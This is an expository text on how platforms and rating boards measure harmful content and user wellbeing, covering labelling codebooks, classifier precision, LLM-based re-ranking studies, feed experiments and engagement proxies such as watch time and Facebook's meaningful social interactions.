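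Game rating boards depend more on what publishers tell them. PEGI (Pan European Game Information), which covers most of Europe, starts with a questionnaire about content such as violence, sex and bad language, and software turns the answers into a provisional rating. For boxed games, PEGI administrators also review the game before release. The American board, the ESRB, has at least three trained raters agree on a rating for each boxed game. The raters work from material that the developer submits. ESRB's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that they don't play the game first because it can last more than 50 hours and unfold differently for each player. The board tests many games after release.

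Checking every game before release is too slow for app stores. PEGI (2026) counts several hundred thousand games on mobile stores and several million on stores for user-made games. PEGI, the ESRB and boards on other continents therefore share a system in which a developer answers one questionnaire and receives ratings immediately. Administrators check a selection afterwards, using keyword searches, download charts and complaints. This is the closest rating boards come to labelling a feed, but the label depends on the creator's honesty, and someone selling a diet plan has little reason to declare that it promotes extreme dieting.

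### Suitability and harm

Most boards rate content by what parents would find suitable rather than by what would injure a child. Under its rules, CARA aims to reflect "the current values of the majority of American parents", and the Motion Picture Association checks its success by asking them. In the survey behind the association's *MPA Film Ratings Maintain High Trust Among Vast Majority of American Parents* (2026), 91% of parents said that ratings help them choose films. The survey is a reasonable test of a system meant to inform parents, but it isn't evidence that PG-13 films do less damage than R-rated ones.

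Patricia Vance, president of the Entertainment Software Rating Board, said in an interview published by the Entertainment Software Association that the board's job is to tell parents what is in games, not to ensure that games are safe. British law requires the British Board of Film Classification to pay special regard to harm to potential viewers when it classifies videos, but its guidelines also follow public opinion.

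Ratings based on suitability and ratings based on harm can conflict for weight-loss content. CARA's criteria include language, violence, nudity, sex and drug use, with a general reference to mature themes, but they don't mention dieting. A cheerful video about eating almost nothing could therefore get a milder rating than a sensible nutrition talk in which the speaker swears twice. A platform that copied suitability ratings would identify much of the content that makes parents uncomfortable but little of the content that harms their children.

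Since June 2026, PEGI has rated new games on the risks in how they work as well as on what they show. The law firm Reed Smith lists the minimum ages. A game that rewards players for returning every day gets at least a 7, and one that takes something away if they don't return gets at least a 12. Paid random items, such as loot boxes, mean at least a 16. A game that lets players talk to one another with no way to block or report anyone gets an 18. PEGI planned to start reclassifying some existing games in October 2026.

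Germany's board made a similar change in 2023. About 30% of the games submitted to it in 2024 had at least one of the newly considered features, and roughly a third of those, or about one game in ten overall, got a higher age rating as a result. The equivalent for a video app would be to rate features such as autoplay or daily streaks, which labels on individual videos can't cover. The age thresholds are still judgements, since no experiment has shown, for example, that login streaks become harmless at seven.

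### Agreement, drift and forbidden fruit

Boards often rate the same content differently, partly because they want to reflect local attitudes. The shared questionnaire for app stores therefore produces a separate rating for each region from the same answers. A board can also change its own rating. PEGI rated the card game *Balatro* 18 for its poker imagery, then lowered the rating to 12 in February 2025 after an appeal.

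In 2001, David Walsh and Douglas Gentile compared industry ratings of films, television programmes and games with parents' judgements. Parents agreed when the industry rated something unsuitable for children, but they found many of the ratings that called something suitable too lenient.

Rating standards also drift over time. Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota examined 1,906 American films released from 1992 to 2003 and found that violence had increased within the PG and PG-13 categories, and that sexual content and swearing had increased within several categories. *New BBFC guidelines published* (Kermode, 2024) reports that Britain's BBFC gradually relaxed its guidelines for three decades before it became stricter on sexual violence, suicide and self-harm. Some drift is intended if ratings are supposed to match parents' views, which change, but drift is an error if ratings are supposed to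 track harm, unless children have become less easily harmed. A platform can detect drift by having this year's labellers relabel a few hundred videos from earlier years without seeing the old labels.

Visible labels can attract the children they are meant to warn off. In a 2009 experiment, Marije Nije Bijvank and colleagues gave 310 Dutch children aged 7 to 17 descriptions of invented video games carrying PEGI labels. Higher age labels and violence symbols made the children want to play the games more, even among seven- and eight-year-olds. Because the games didn't exist, the study couldn't test whether the children would actually play them. The result is still a reason to be careful with warnings such as "this video may promote disordered eating". A platform can avoid the problem by using labels only for ranking, where viewers never see them.

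A visible label has no effect if parents ignore it. In PEGI's survey of 5,114 parents, about four in five knew its labels, and half of those parents said they always followed the guidance when buying games.

### Instagram's "PG-13" accounts

On 14 October 2025, Meta announced that content on Instagram's Teen Accounts would be "guided by" the PG-13 rating. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which owns the PG-13 trademark, objected the same day and sent a cease-and-desist letter two weeks later. In the letter, the MPA argued that Meta couldn't be guided by PG-13 because Meta didn't follow the association's process, in which parents watch entire films, and seemed to rely heavily on AI instead. Meta replied that it wanted parents to understand its policies better and had never meant to suggest a partnership (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of 'PG-13 ratings'*).

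In December Meta changed the phrase to "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+". Meta and the Motion Picture Association announced an agreement on 31 March 2026, which took effect on 15 April. Under the terms given in the Association's *Meta Agrees to MPA's Limits on "PG-13" References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026), Meta would substantially reduce its references to PG-13 and add a disclaimer that includes the sentence "Our content moderation systems are not the same as a movie ratings board." Meta kept the content settings.

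The dispute was about a trademark and parents' trust in it, so the agreement doesn't settle whether the settings protect teenagers. But the MPA raised a valid objection to the method. A PG-13 rating applies to one film that raters have watched from beginning to end, and several of its criteria only make sense for a work of that length. The limit of one harsh expletive, applied separately to each 30-second video, would allow 240 of them in two hours. Under the rules, a PG-13 film also generally won't contain realistic violence that is extreme or persistent, and a rater can't judge persistence from one clip.

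Meta's defence is also reasonable, since parents know what PG-13 means and few will read a platform's content policy. But the familiar name is useful only if it describes the feed accurately. A parent who sees "PG-13" may assume that a person has checked the content and that the rating covers dieting and body image. A platform would inform parents better by publishing what its settings filter out and how often they fail.

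### Writing a codebook and measuring agreement

A platform that wants labels for millions of videos has to start with people labelling a few thousand. Their written instructions are called a codebook. For a label such as "promotes extreme dieting", an entry would include:

1. One question with a yes-or-no answer, such as "Does the video present extreme dieting as something to copy or admire?"
2. The material to examine, which should include the sound, caption and hashtags as well as the pictures.
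3. Clear examples of both answers, including recovery diaries and medical advice among the noes.
4. Rulings on borderline cases, added with a date as they come up.
5. An option for "can't tell".

Each label should cover one kind of harm. A before-and-after clip featuring a herbal tea, for example, needs separate labels for extreme dieting, body stigma and a misleading health claim. If the codebook asked only "Is this harmful?", two labellers could both answer yes for different reasons, and their answers would not show that they disagreed about whether the photographs stigmatised bodies.

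Next, at least two people label the same videos without seeing each other's answers. The share of videos on which they agree can be misleading, because people who answer "no" to nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance if each labeller kept the same overall rate of yes answers but gave them to videos at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two people label 200 weight-loss videos:

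| | Second labeller: yes | Second labeller: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeller: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First labeller: no | 10 | 160 | 170 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

They agree on 180 of the 200 videos, or 90%. Each says yes to 15%, so chance agreement is 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61. Under a common rule of thumb, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as substantial agreement, although the cut-offs are arbitrary.

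Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when harmful videos are rare. In a hypothetical random sample of 1,000 videos from the whole app, two labellers both rate 2 videos harmful, each rates 3 harmful that the other does not, and both rate the remaining 992 not harmful. They agree on 99.4% of all the videos but on only 2 of the 8 that at least one of them rated harmful, and kappa is only 0.40.

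A random sample like this also contains too few harmful videos to learn much from. The team should add a second sample of videos that are likely to be harmful, for instance from user reports, and keep the two samples separate, because only the random one shows how common the content is. If kappa is low, the team should review the disagreements and rewrite the unclear parts of the codebook. They should then test the new version on different videos, because agreement on the same ones would mostly reflect the labellers' memory of the discussion.

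Some disagreement will remain even when the instructions are clear, for instance between labellers who have had an eating disorder and those who haven't. The team should store every vote along with the labeller's background, because a majority vote would hide these differences. High agreement doesn't prove that a label is right, since labellers can apply a bad definition consistently.

### From labels to a classifier

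A classifier is a model that predicts the label for videos nobody has checked. A platform can train one on tens of thousands of labelled examples, or give a large language model the codebook and prompt it to label each video. The second approach needs far fewer examples, and the team can change the definition in an afternoon. It usually costs more per video, so a company might use the language model to label a large sample and then train a cheaper model to reproduce those labels. Either way, the team should reserve some human-labelled videos for testing only.

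As with the model that guessed which users had an eating disorder, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong even if its error rates look low. Suppose that 0.5% of videos are harmful, and that a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 videos:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 1,990 | 2,440 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 97,510 | 97,560 |
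| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Only 450 of the 2,440 flagged videos are harmful, or about 18%. This share is called precision, and the 90% is called recall. If *π* is the prevalence of harmful content, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless videos wrongly flagged, then:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.005 \times 0.9}{0.005 \times 0.9 + 0.995 \times 0.02} \approx 0.18$$

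Harmless videos outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

Whether 18% is good enough depends on what the platform does with flagged videos. In the earlier example about the consequences of mistakes, demotion was worthwhile for any video with more than a 20% chance of being harmful, and removal only above 75%. Demoting every video this classifier flags would therefore not quite be worthwhile, and removing them all would be indefensible. Sending them to human reviewers would be sensible, because the reviewers would check 2,440 videos instead of 100,000 and still see nine-tenths of the harmful ones.

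A team can also raise precision by making the classifier stricter about what it flags. If it caught 70% of harmful videos and wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless ones, 54% of its flags would be correct, but it would miss 150 harmful videos instead of 50. The team could instead apply the classifier only where harmful content is common. If a tenth of weight-loss videos were harmful, the original error rates would give a precision of 83%. The true figure would probably be lower, because harmless weight-loss videos are easier to mistake for harmful ones than cat videos are.

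### Testing by language and group

Overall error rates can hide the fact that a classifier works well for most people and badly for the rest. Suppose 80% of the 100,000 videos are in English and 20% are in other languages. Harmful content is equally common in both groups, and the classifier catches 90% of it in both.

| | Videos | Harmless videos wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
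|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80,000 | 1% | 360 | 796 | 31% |
| Other languages | 20,000 | 6% | 90 | 1,194 | 7% |
| All | 100,000 | 2% | 450 | 1,990 | 18% |

The bottom row shows the classifier from the previous example. A company that tested only the total would not learn that 93% of its flags in other languages were wrong, or that creators working in those languages were six times as likely to have a harmless video demoted.

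The same check is necessary for groups of people and kinds of account. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* cites earlier research in which members of minority groups reported that platforms had treated their posts about racism as hate speech, because the posts repeated the abuse they described. An eating disorder classifier may similarly mislabel recovery accounts, because they use much of the vocabulary of the illness. Videos by larger people should have a separate test too, in case the classifier associates their bodies with weight-loss content.

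To estimate a classifier's recall in one language to within about six percentage points, a team needs about 100 harmful videos in that language. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the team would have to label about 20,000 randomly chosen videos to find them. Because this takes so much labelling, companies will be tempted to test only their most used languages, although the classifier probably works best in those.

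### Language models that score and re-rank posts

Several research teams have tested whether language models can label posts well enough for the labels to be used in ranking. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o score posts from X on 19 basic human values, such as caring, achievement and tradition. The model gave each value a score from 0 (absent) to 6 (strongly expressed). On 4,562 posts that at least four people had also labelled, its scores differed from the mean human score by an average of 0.95 points, compared with 1.07 points between a single human labeller and the mean of the others.

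The model was therefore about as good as one more labeller, and perhaps slightly worse than the comparison suggests, because its scores were compared with the average of all the labellers, while each person's were compared with the average of the others, which is a little noisier. Matching the average is also of limited value when content affects people differently, since a model that always agreed with the typical viewer would miss anything that only a viewer with an eating disorder would notice.

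In the paper's first experiment, 141 people compared two versions of their own feed, one ranked by a value they held strongly and one in X's usual order. They identified the value-ranked feed in 76% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. The rate varied from 100% for preserving nature to 47% for avoiding upsetting others. In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves, and the feeds became harder to recognise as people combined more values. These results show that the labels change a feed in ways people can see, but not that anybody was better off with the new feed.

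Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, used YouTube videos labelled for six categories of harm, including clickbait, addictive content and physical harm. They built sequences of 20 videos and showed a language model two videos at a time, asking which was more harmful. A video gained a point each time the model chose it, and neither gained a point if the model rated both harmless. They then moved the videos with the most points to the bottom of the sequence.

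The researchers scored each ordering from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible), with the top positions counting most. Re-ranking raised the score by 9% when 10% of the videos were harmful, and by 51% when half were. It also beat two commercial classifiers, one from Google and one from OpenAI. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because Google's tool detects toxic comments and was not designed to recognise clickbait or dangerous challenges. On a dataset of toxic comments, Google's tool did about as well as the language model.

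No users took part, so the test shows only that the model could sort videos in roughly the right order. The method would also be expensive in a real feed, because comparing every pair of 20 videos in both orders takes 380 queries, and 300 candidates would take almost 90,000. Oak and colleagues used GPT-3.5, now several generations old, and gave it only text. Newer models that can process video would presumably do better, especially with before-and-after clips, where the text may reveal very little.

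### Experiments on real feeds

The best evidence comes from experiments that changed what people saw, and most of these experiments concerned politics. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), GPT-4 scored posts for antidemocratic attitudes, and the researchers moved high-scoring posts down a test feed. Average hostility towards the other party was 69.3 among people who saw this feed and 74.8 among those who saw one ranked by engagement. The two groups spent similar amounts of time on their feeds.

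*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to people's own feeds on X. A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these features counted as polarising. The experiment had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, with feeds changed only in the last seven. One part of the experiment moved polarising posts down the feed, which reduced exposure to them by 91%, and another part added more of them.

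People who saw fewer of the posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). The emotional results are more relevant to health. In short surveys inside the feed, they rated their anger about 5 points lower and their sadness about 4 points lower than the control group did, on a 100-point scale. Seeing more of the posts had the opposite effect. But a survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions. Labels can evidently change how people feel while they are reading a feed, though the effect may not last until the next day.

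*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, published in March 2026, ran for much longer. Its 9,386 participants used Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months with either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives, all of which used language models to find posts to promote or add. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on wellbeing, but the experiment could have missed a small effect. It also changed feeds only on desktop computers.

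Users reported a slightly worse experience, by 0.038 SD. Two of the five rankings caused most of the decline. One added posts from 95 news sources that experts considered credible, and the other promoted posts that challenged political stereotypes. Both improved the quality of the feed by an outside standard, but they may have pushed out posts that users valued, or the news may have been depressing. A third ranking promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage. It reduced hostility by 0.042 SD without a significant decline in users' reported experience, which suggests that the choice of label matters more than the general aim of improving quality.

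None of these experiments labelled diet or body-image content. The obvious next experiment would use the same browser extension to rank such videos lower for a random half of volunteers, and ask all of them about body satisfaction, both in the feed and a few weeks later.

### Quality scores as a proxy for wellbeing

A platform turns a label into a quality score by putting it into the value function, for example by subtracting points in proportion to the predicted chance that a video promotes extreme dieting. Such a score is a limited proxy for wellbeing because it does not depend on who is watching. A video that lists calorie counts gets the same score whether the viewer is a dietitian or someone recovering from an eating disorder.

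The value-ranking study suggests a partial remedy. Its classifier gave each post the same scores for everyone, but the ranking multiplied those scores by weights from −1 to 1 that each user chose for the different values. A platform could score how strongly a video focuses on body weight, from 0 to 6, and let viewers choose how much that score counts. A video scoring 5 would lose 5 points for someone who chose −1 and none for someone who left the setting at 0. Like other user controls, this would help only the people who used it.

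A quality score also reflects the judgement of whoever wrote it. One set of scores in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge rewarded compassion, curiosity and reasoning, but an angry post by a patient whose clinic had dismissed her symptoms might score badly on all three. Language models also tend to favour Western values, according to the value-ranking paper. Publishing the codebook at least lets people object to it. Film raters have become more open in this way. In November 2025, Deseret News (2025) reported on a new guide for parents that explains each common phrase in a rating, after years in which the MPA had disclosed little. Film-makers can also appeal against a rating, and creators should have a similar right when a platform demotes their videos.

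Creators will adapt to the score once it affects how many people they reach. Film-makers already do this openly. A producer can submit several versions of a film before accepting a rating, and CARA's rules allow its chairperson to space out the screenings so that raters don't become less sensitive to the content. A creator on a video app can try a new version every day for free.

The platform wants some of this adaptation. If calling a body "lazy" in a caption reduces views, creators may stop writing such captions, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge suggests that changes like these could eventually matter more than the re-ranking. But a creator can also keep the message and change only what the classifier detects, by misspelling a word, using a code word such as "unalive" for suicide, or moving the text into a picture. Publishing the codebook makes this evasion a little easier, though a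 platform can limit it by publishing the definitions and keeping the classifier's thresholds and features private.

Evasion also makes the platform's own figures look better. Suppose a classifier catches 450 of 500 harmful videos, and creators then learn to disguise a third of those 450. The classifier now flags only 300, so detected harm falls by a third, although users see at least as much harmful content as before. To discover this, the team would need to have people label a fresh random sample every month or so and compare their labels with the classifier's.

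## Using behaviour as a proxy

Labelling content takes reviewers, codebooks and regular checks. Behaviour takes much less work to measure, because platforms already log it. A platform that uses these logs as a proxy for wellbeing has to assume that people mostly choose what is good for them, which economists call revealed preference. The assumption holds better for some kinds of behaviour than for others.

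### From clicks to watch time

A click shows that a title and thumbnail interested someone who hadn't yet seen the video. Until 2012, YouTube chose its recommended videos largely by clicks. YouTube compared this to suggesting a television programme because many people had flipped past it, in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012). Some creators learned to exploit the system, including the "Reply Girls", who were known for getting irrelevant videos recommended. WNYC Studios interviewed Cristos Goodrow, who worked on YouTube's recommendations, about them.

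In March 2012 YouTube made watch time the leading signal, though it still counted clicks. YouTube later said that views immediately dropped by 20%, but it also reported that more users kept coming back in the long run. According to BW Businessworld, Goodrow argued for the change on the grounds that people's time is precious, so they must value whatever they spend it on.

Watch time is a better measure than clicks because the viewer has at least seen some of the video. But it favours longer videos, since ten minutes of an abandoned fasting vlog count for more than a three-minute recipe watched to the end. Early changes in watch time can also mislead a company about the long-term effect of a decision. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen. YouTube now acknowledges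 that "not all watchtime is equal". Goodrow's example is staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of late-night viewing like Goodrow's. It compares the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. The model assumes the platform is trying to make its users happy, so greed can't explain its mistake.

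Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and the model treats its preferences as what the user really wants.

| Parameter | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Moreishness | Chance that an item makes the impulsive self continue |
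| *q* | Span | Chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more |
| *v* | Value | Average benefit of an item while the reflective self still wants more |
| *W* | Outside option | Benefit of spending the same time on something else |

A session has two phases. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, the user gains *v* − *W* from each item. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self continues for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs the user *W*. The expected benefit *S* and session length *T* are therefore:

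$$E[S] = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away and both are zero. The example below uses invented numbers, with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Feed | *p* | *q* | Videos per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking lessons | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| Before-and-after clips | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
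| Better cooking lessons | 0.20 | 0.886 | 9 | 8.5 |
| More gripping clips | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the cooking lessons with before-and-after clips makes sessions 71% longer and cuts the user's benefit by 79%. She wants five videos in both cases, but with the clips she watches another four. Better cooking lessons would lengthen the session by the same amount while making her much better off, and a platform that measures only session length can't tell the two changes apart. If the clips were slightly more gripping, she would delete the app. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if only moreishness varies, the feed with the longest sessions gives the user no net benefit.

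They also proved that longer sessions can leave users worse off only if the content is more moreish, or if it holds their interest for longer but gives less value per item, as when a creator spreads one recipe over six videos. If nothing in the feed is very moreish and all of it has similar value, maximising engagement is nearly as good as maximising the user's benefit. Watch time is therefore a reasonable way to choose between two cooking lessons, but it is risky when one of the options is a before-and-after clip.

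The model explains how more use could leave someone worse off, but not how often this happens, because nobody has measured *p* for a real feed of diet videos. It also assumes that users can accurately predict how much they will benefit from a visit, and it leaves out habit.

### Optimising what a platform can measure

Engagement can be a poor guide to what people value, even if they have perfect self-control. In the model in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), a user repeatedly chooses between the best item in a set of recommendations and something outside the app. Most users prefer popular content and a minority prefer niche content, but the system can't distinguish the two groups at first. A user with niche tastes may still click on a popular video because it is better than her alternative outside the app. If a popular video is worth 1 to her and a niche one 10, she clicks once either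 way, so a system that maximises clicks gains little from learning which she prefers.

The paper's alternative is to recommend a mixture of popular and niche items at first and learn from what users choose. In one numerical comparison, this reduced engagement by 0.12% and raised users' benefit by 53.4%. The size of the gain depends on the model's assumptions, but showing a few unfamiliar items alongside safe ones has little downside because users can ignore them. Someone who accepts diet videos might turn out to prefer swimming lessons. To protect users' health, the platform would have to exclude some niches from the experiment, such as pro-eating-disorder content.

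Adding a second measure doesn't necessarily help. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) describes a hypothetical recommender whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of interactions, diversity and community wellbeing. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. A balanced system scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. If the designers optimise only revenue and interaction quality, those scores can reach about 7.1 each, but diversity and wellbeing drop to zero and the total falls to 14.1. In the paper's simulation, the total rises at first and then falls, whichever of the four the designers leave out. The trade-off is built into the example, and a real platform may find changes that improve all four. Still, early gains are weak evidence that a proxy will remain safe as optimisation continues.

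### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook made its best-known attempt at a healthier behavioural proxy in January 2018. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, announced that its News Feed would favour posts from friends and family and posts that start conversations. The health argument came from research on passive use, such as an experiment described in Fortune (2017), in which students who spent ten minutes only reading Facebook reported a worse mood than those who posted or talked to friends. The evidence was never conclusive, and the later study of 63 Dutch teenagers suggested the opposite.

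*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that Facebook also had a commercial motive, because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. The company used a points system to measure "meaningful social interactions" (MSI).

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 or 30 (accounts differ) |
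| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook multiplied the points for an interaction by 0.5 if the people were only members of the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that Facebook set the scale in just over a month, using surveys of more than 69,000 people and experiments on which kinds of feedback led users to post more. The survey respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about how, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. The scale still gave a bare reshare five times as many points as a like.

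A comment needed only five different words to count as significant. If two strangers exchanged ten insults that met this threshold under a before-and-after clip, they would generate 10 × 30 × 0.3 = 90 points, the same as 90 likes at full weight. The formula measured how much people interacted but did not distinguish friendly exchanges from hostile ones.

MSI's effect on use is unclear. On 31 January 2018 Facebook said that feed changes had cut time on the site by about 5% (Fortune, 2018), or roughly 50 million hours a day (Nieman Lab). But Facebook had announced MSI less than three weeks earlier, so most of that drop probably came from other changes. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent declined, while the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. A 2019 internal note quoted by Metz lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that rose. By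 early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased sessions.

Facebook's data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, and many said their feeds had got worse. A holdout comparison that year found a 0.5% rise in the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people, comparing those who had the recent Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) changes with a six-month holdout group, and found no difference in general wellbeing. A survey that large could reliably detect an average effect of about 0.02 standard deviations if the two groups were equal in size, or about 0.03 if only a tenth of respondents were in the holdout. The changes therefore almost certainly did not improve average wellbeing enough to justify their name, though a small group could have gained or lost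 much more than the average.

The survey also couldn't detect harm that reached both groups, and people in the holdout group would have seen the angrier posts that the change encouraged too. Jonah Peretti, then chief executive of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had moved its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. The evidence for this effect is mostly complaints from publishers and parties, who had their own reasons to dislike losing reach, but Facebook's researchers also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

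In spring 2020 Facebook stopped boosting civic and health posts based on the shares and comments it expected them to get further down the chain of reshares. Early tests had shown that this change reduced the spread of false content. When staff proposed extending it, Mark Zuckerberg was open to a test but ruled out a launch "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", according to an internal memo. MSI (meaningful social interactions) was a measure introduced partly for users' wellbeing, and it had become a reason to reject a safety improvement. This is a clear case of Goodhart's law.

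### Retention and considered choice

Retention is more likely than time spent to reflect considered choice, because someone who opens an app in the morning hasn't yet seen the video that will keep her there. A Facebook employee made the case for retention in a training video that Hagey and Horwitz quote, saying, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

The two-selves model supports this argument up to a point. Suppose the value of the user's alternatives, *W*, varies daily and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 2, and she opens the app only when she expects to benefit. With the cooking lessons from the earlier example, she would visit on 94% of days and watch 5.25 videos per visit. With the before-and-after clips, she would visit on only 41% of days and watch nine per visit. Average session length would rise, but total viewing would fall from 4.9 videos a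 day to 3.7. The platform could detect this problem by tracking visits, but not from session length alone.

People also return out of habit, because a notification arrived or because their friends are there. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that habit may play a major role in overuse. They also note that a video embedded in another site or in a message reaches people who never decided to open the app. The deactivation experiments suggest that retention can stay high even when leaving would help users.

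The considered-choice argument is weakest for the people a health policy most needs to protect. Someone with an eating disorder may check a feed of diet videos ten times a day because she is ill. A fall in retention is a useful warning that users value the app less, but a rise provides little evidence that they are healthier. Cunningham and colleagues' workshop participants found that high-effort and deliberate actions, such as writing a longer comment or following a creator, tend to matter more for long-term retention than casual ones. Those actions help predict who will return, but they also provide little evidence about users' health.

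### What chronological feeds do to time spent

Companies and researchers have tested how ranking affects use by giving some people a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. These feeds usually keep some quality filters.

| Experiment | Effect of the chronological feed on use |
|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Time spent down 3% after ten days and still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | Time spent down 20% over three months |
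| Instagram, 2020 | Time spent down 10% over three months |
| Twitter, long-term holdout from 2016 | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |
| X, 2023 | Small, statistically insignificant change in engagement |

The first four results are from Cunningham and colleagues' review. The X experiment is from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), which assigned active US users to the chronological or the algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes the reverse move as having a mild effect. In its own model of all users switching, users lost an average of 1.5 retweets each, but engagement rose in about a third of the runs.

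Ranking by engagement evidently makes people use most platforms more, but the extra use doesn't show whether they are better off. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found that, in the 2020 experiments, the chronological feed reduced uncivil content on Facebook but raised the share of untrustworthy content by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. These experiments don't isolate the effect of engagement ranking, because the companies' normal rankings also included quality terms. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found an advantage for the chronological feed on Twitter, where tweets chosen for engagement left people with a worse view of their political opponents.

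A chronological feed would protect a casual viewer from a sudden run of recommended weight-loss clips. It would do little for someone who already follows thirty diet accounts, and it could worsen her feed by removing whatever the platform does to add variety.

### Less use as a sign of health

If more use doesn't prove that people are better off, a platform or regulator could aim for less use instead. California has done this for children. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* that the state's law SB 976 limits minors to one hour of feed a day by default and requires parental consent for personalised feeds. On 5 August 2026 a federal judge refused to block these provisions while Meta, TikTok and YouTube challenge them.

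The case for a daily cap rests partly on the small benefits of deactivation and partly on what else a child could do with the time. But a cap treats every minute alike. Suppose a teenager watches for three hours a day and a fifth of her feed, or 36 minutes, is about weight loss. If those videos are evenly spread, a one-hour cap reduces this to 12 minutes. But an engagement-based ranking may first show the videos she finds hardest to resist. If weight-loss videos fill 40% of the first hour, she still sees 24 minutes of them, and most of what the cap removes is other videos. The cap reduces her exposure in both cases, but a content limit could reduce it further while leaving her more time for videos she enjoys.

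A night-time block has a clearer purpose because it targets lost sleep, an identifiable harm obviously linked to late use. The natural test is to switch the block on for a random group and ask how long they sleep. Measuring minutes in the app after midnight would be a poor substitute, because a teenager blocked from one app can open another.

Optional breaks are gentler than caps, and the two-selves model shows when they help. Suppose a platform replaces one video in ten with a break that has no value or moreishness and does not change the reflective self's interest.

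| Feed | Videos watched, before and after | Benefit, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking lessons | 5.25 → 5.2 | 4.75 → 4.2 |
| Before-and-after clips | 9 → 7.3 | 1 → 1.9 |

The breaks nearly double the benefit of the moreish feed because they give the reflective self a chance to leave. They are a minor nuisance in the other feed. The platform can also learn from the breaks, because if people often leave at one, they had probably stayed longer than they wanted to.

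### Compulsive use and the dispute over addiction

Measures of compulsive use assess whether someone has lost control, so they can distinguish a person who happily spends three hours a day in an app from one who keeps failing to stop after 30 minutes. *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019) combined a survey of 20,000 US Facebook users with four weeks of their activity records. Combining the two lets a company look for behaviour that accompanies reported problems. The paper calls its measure self-reported problematic use because a diagnosis would require assessment by a professional.

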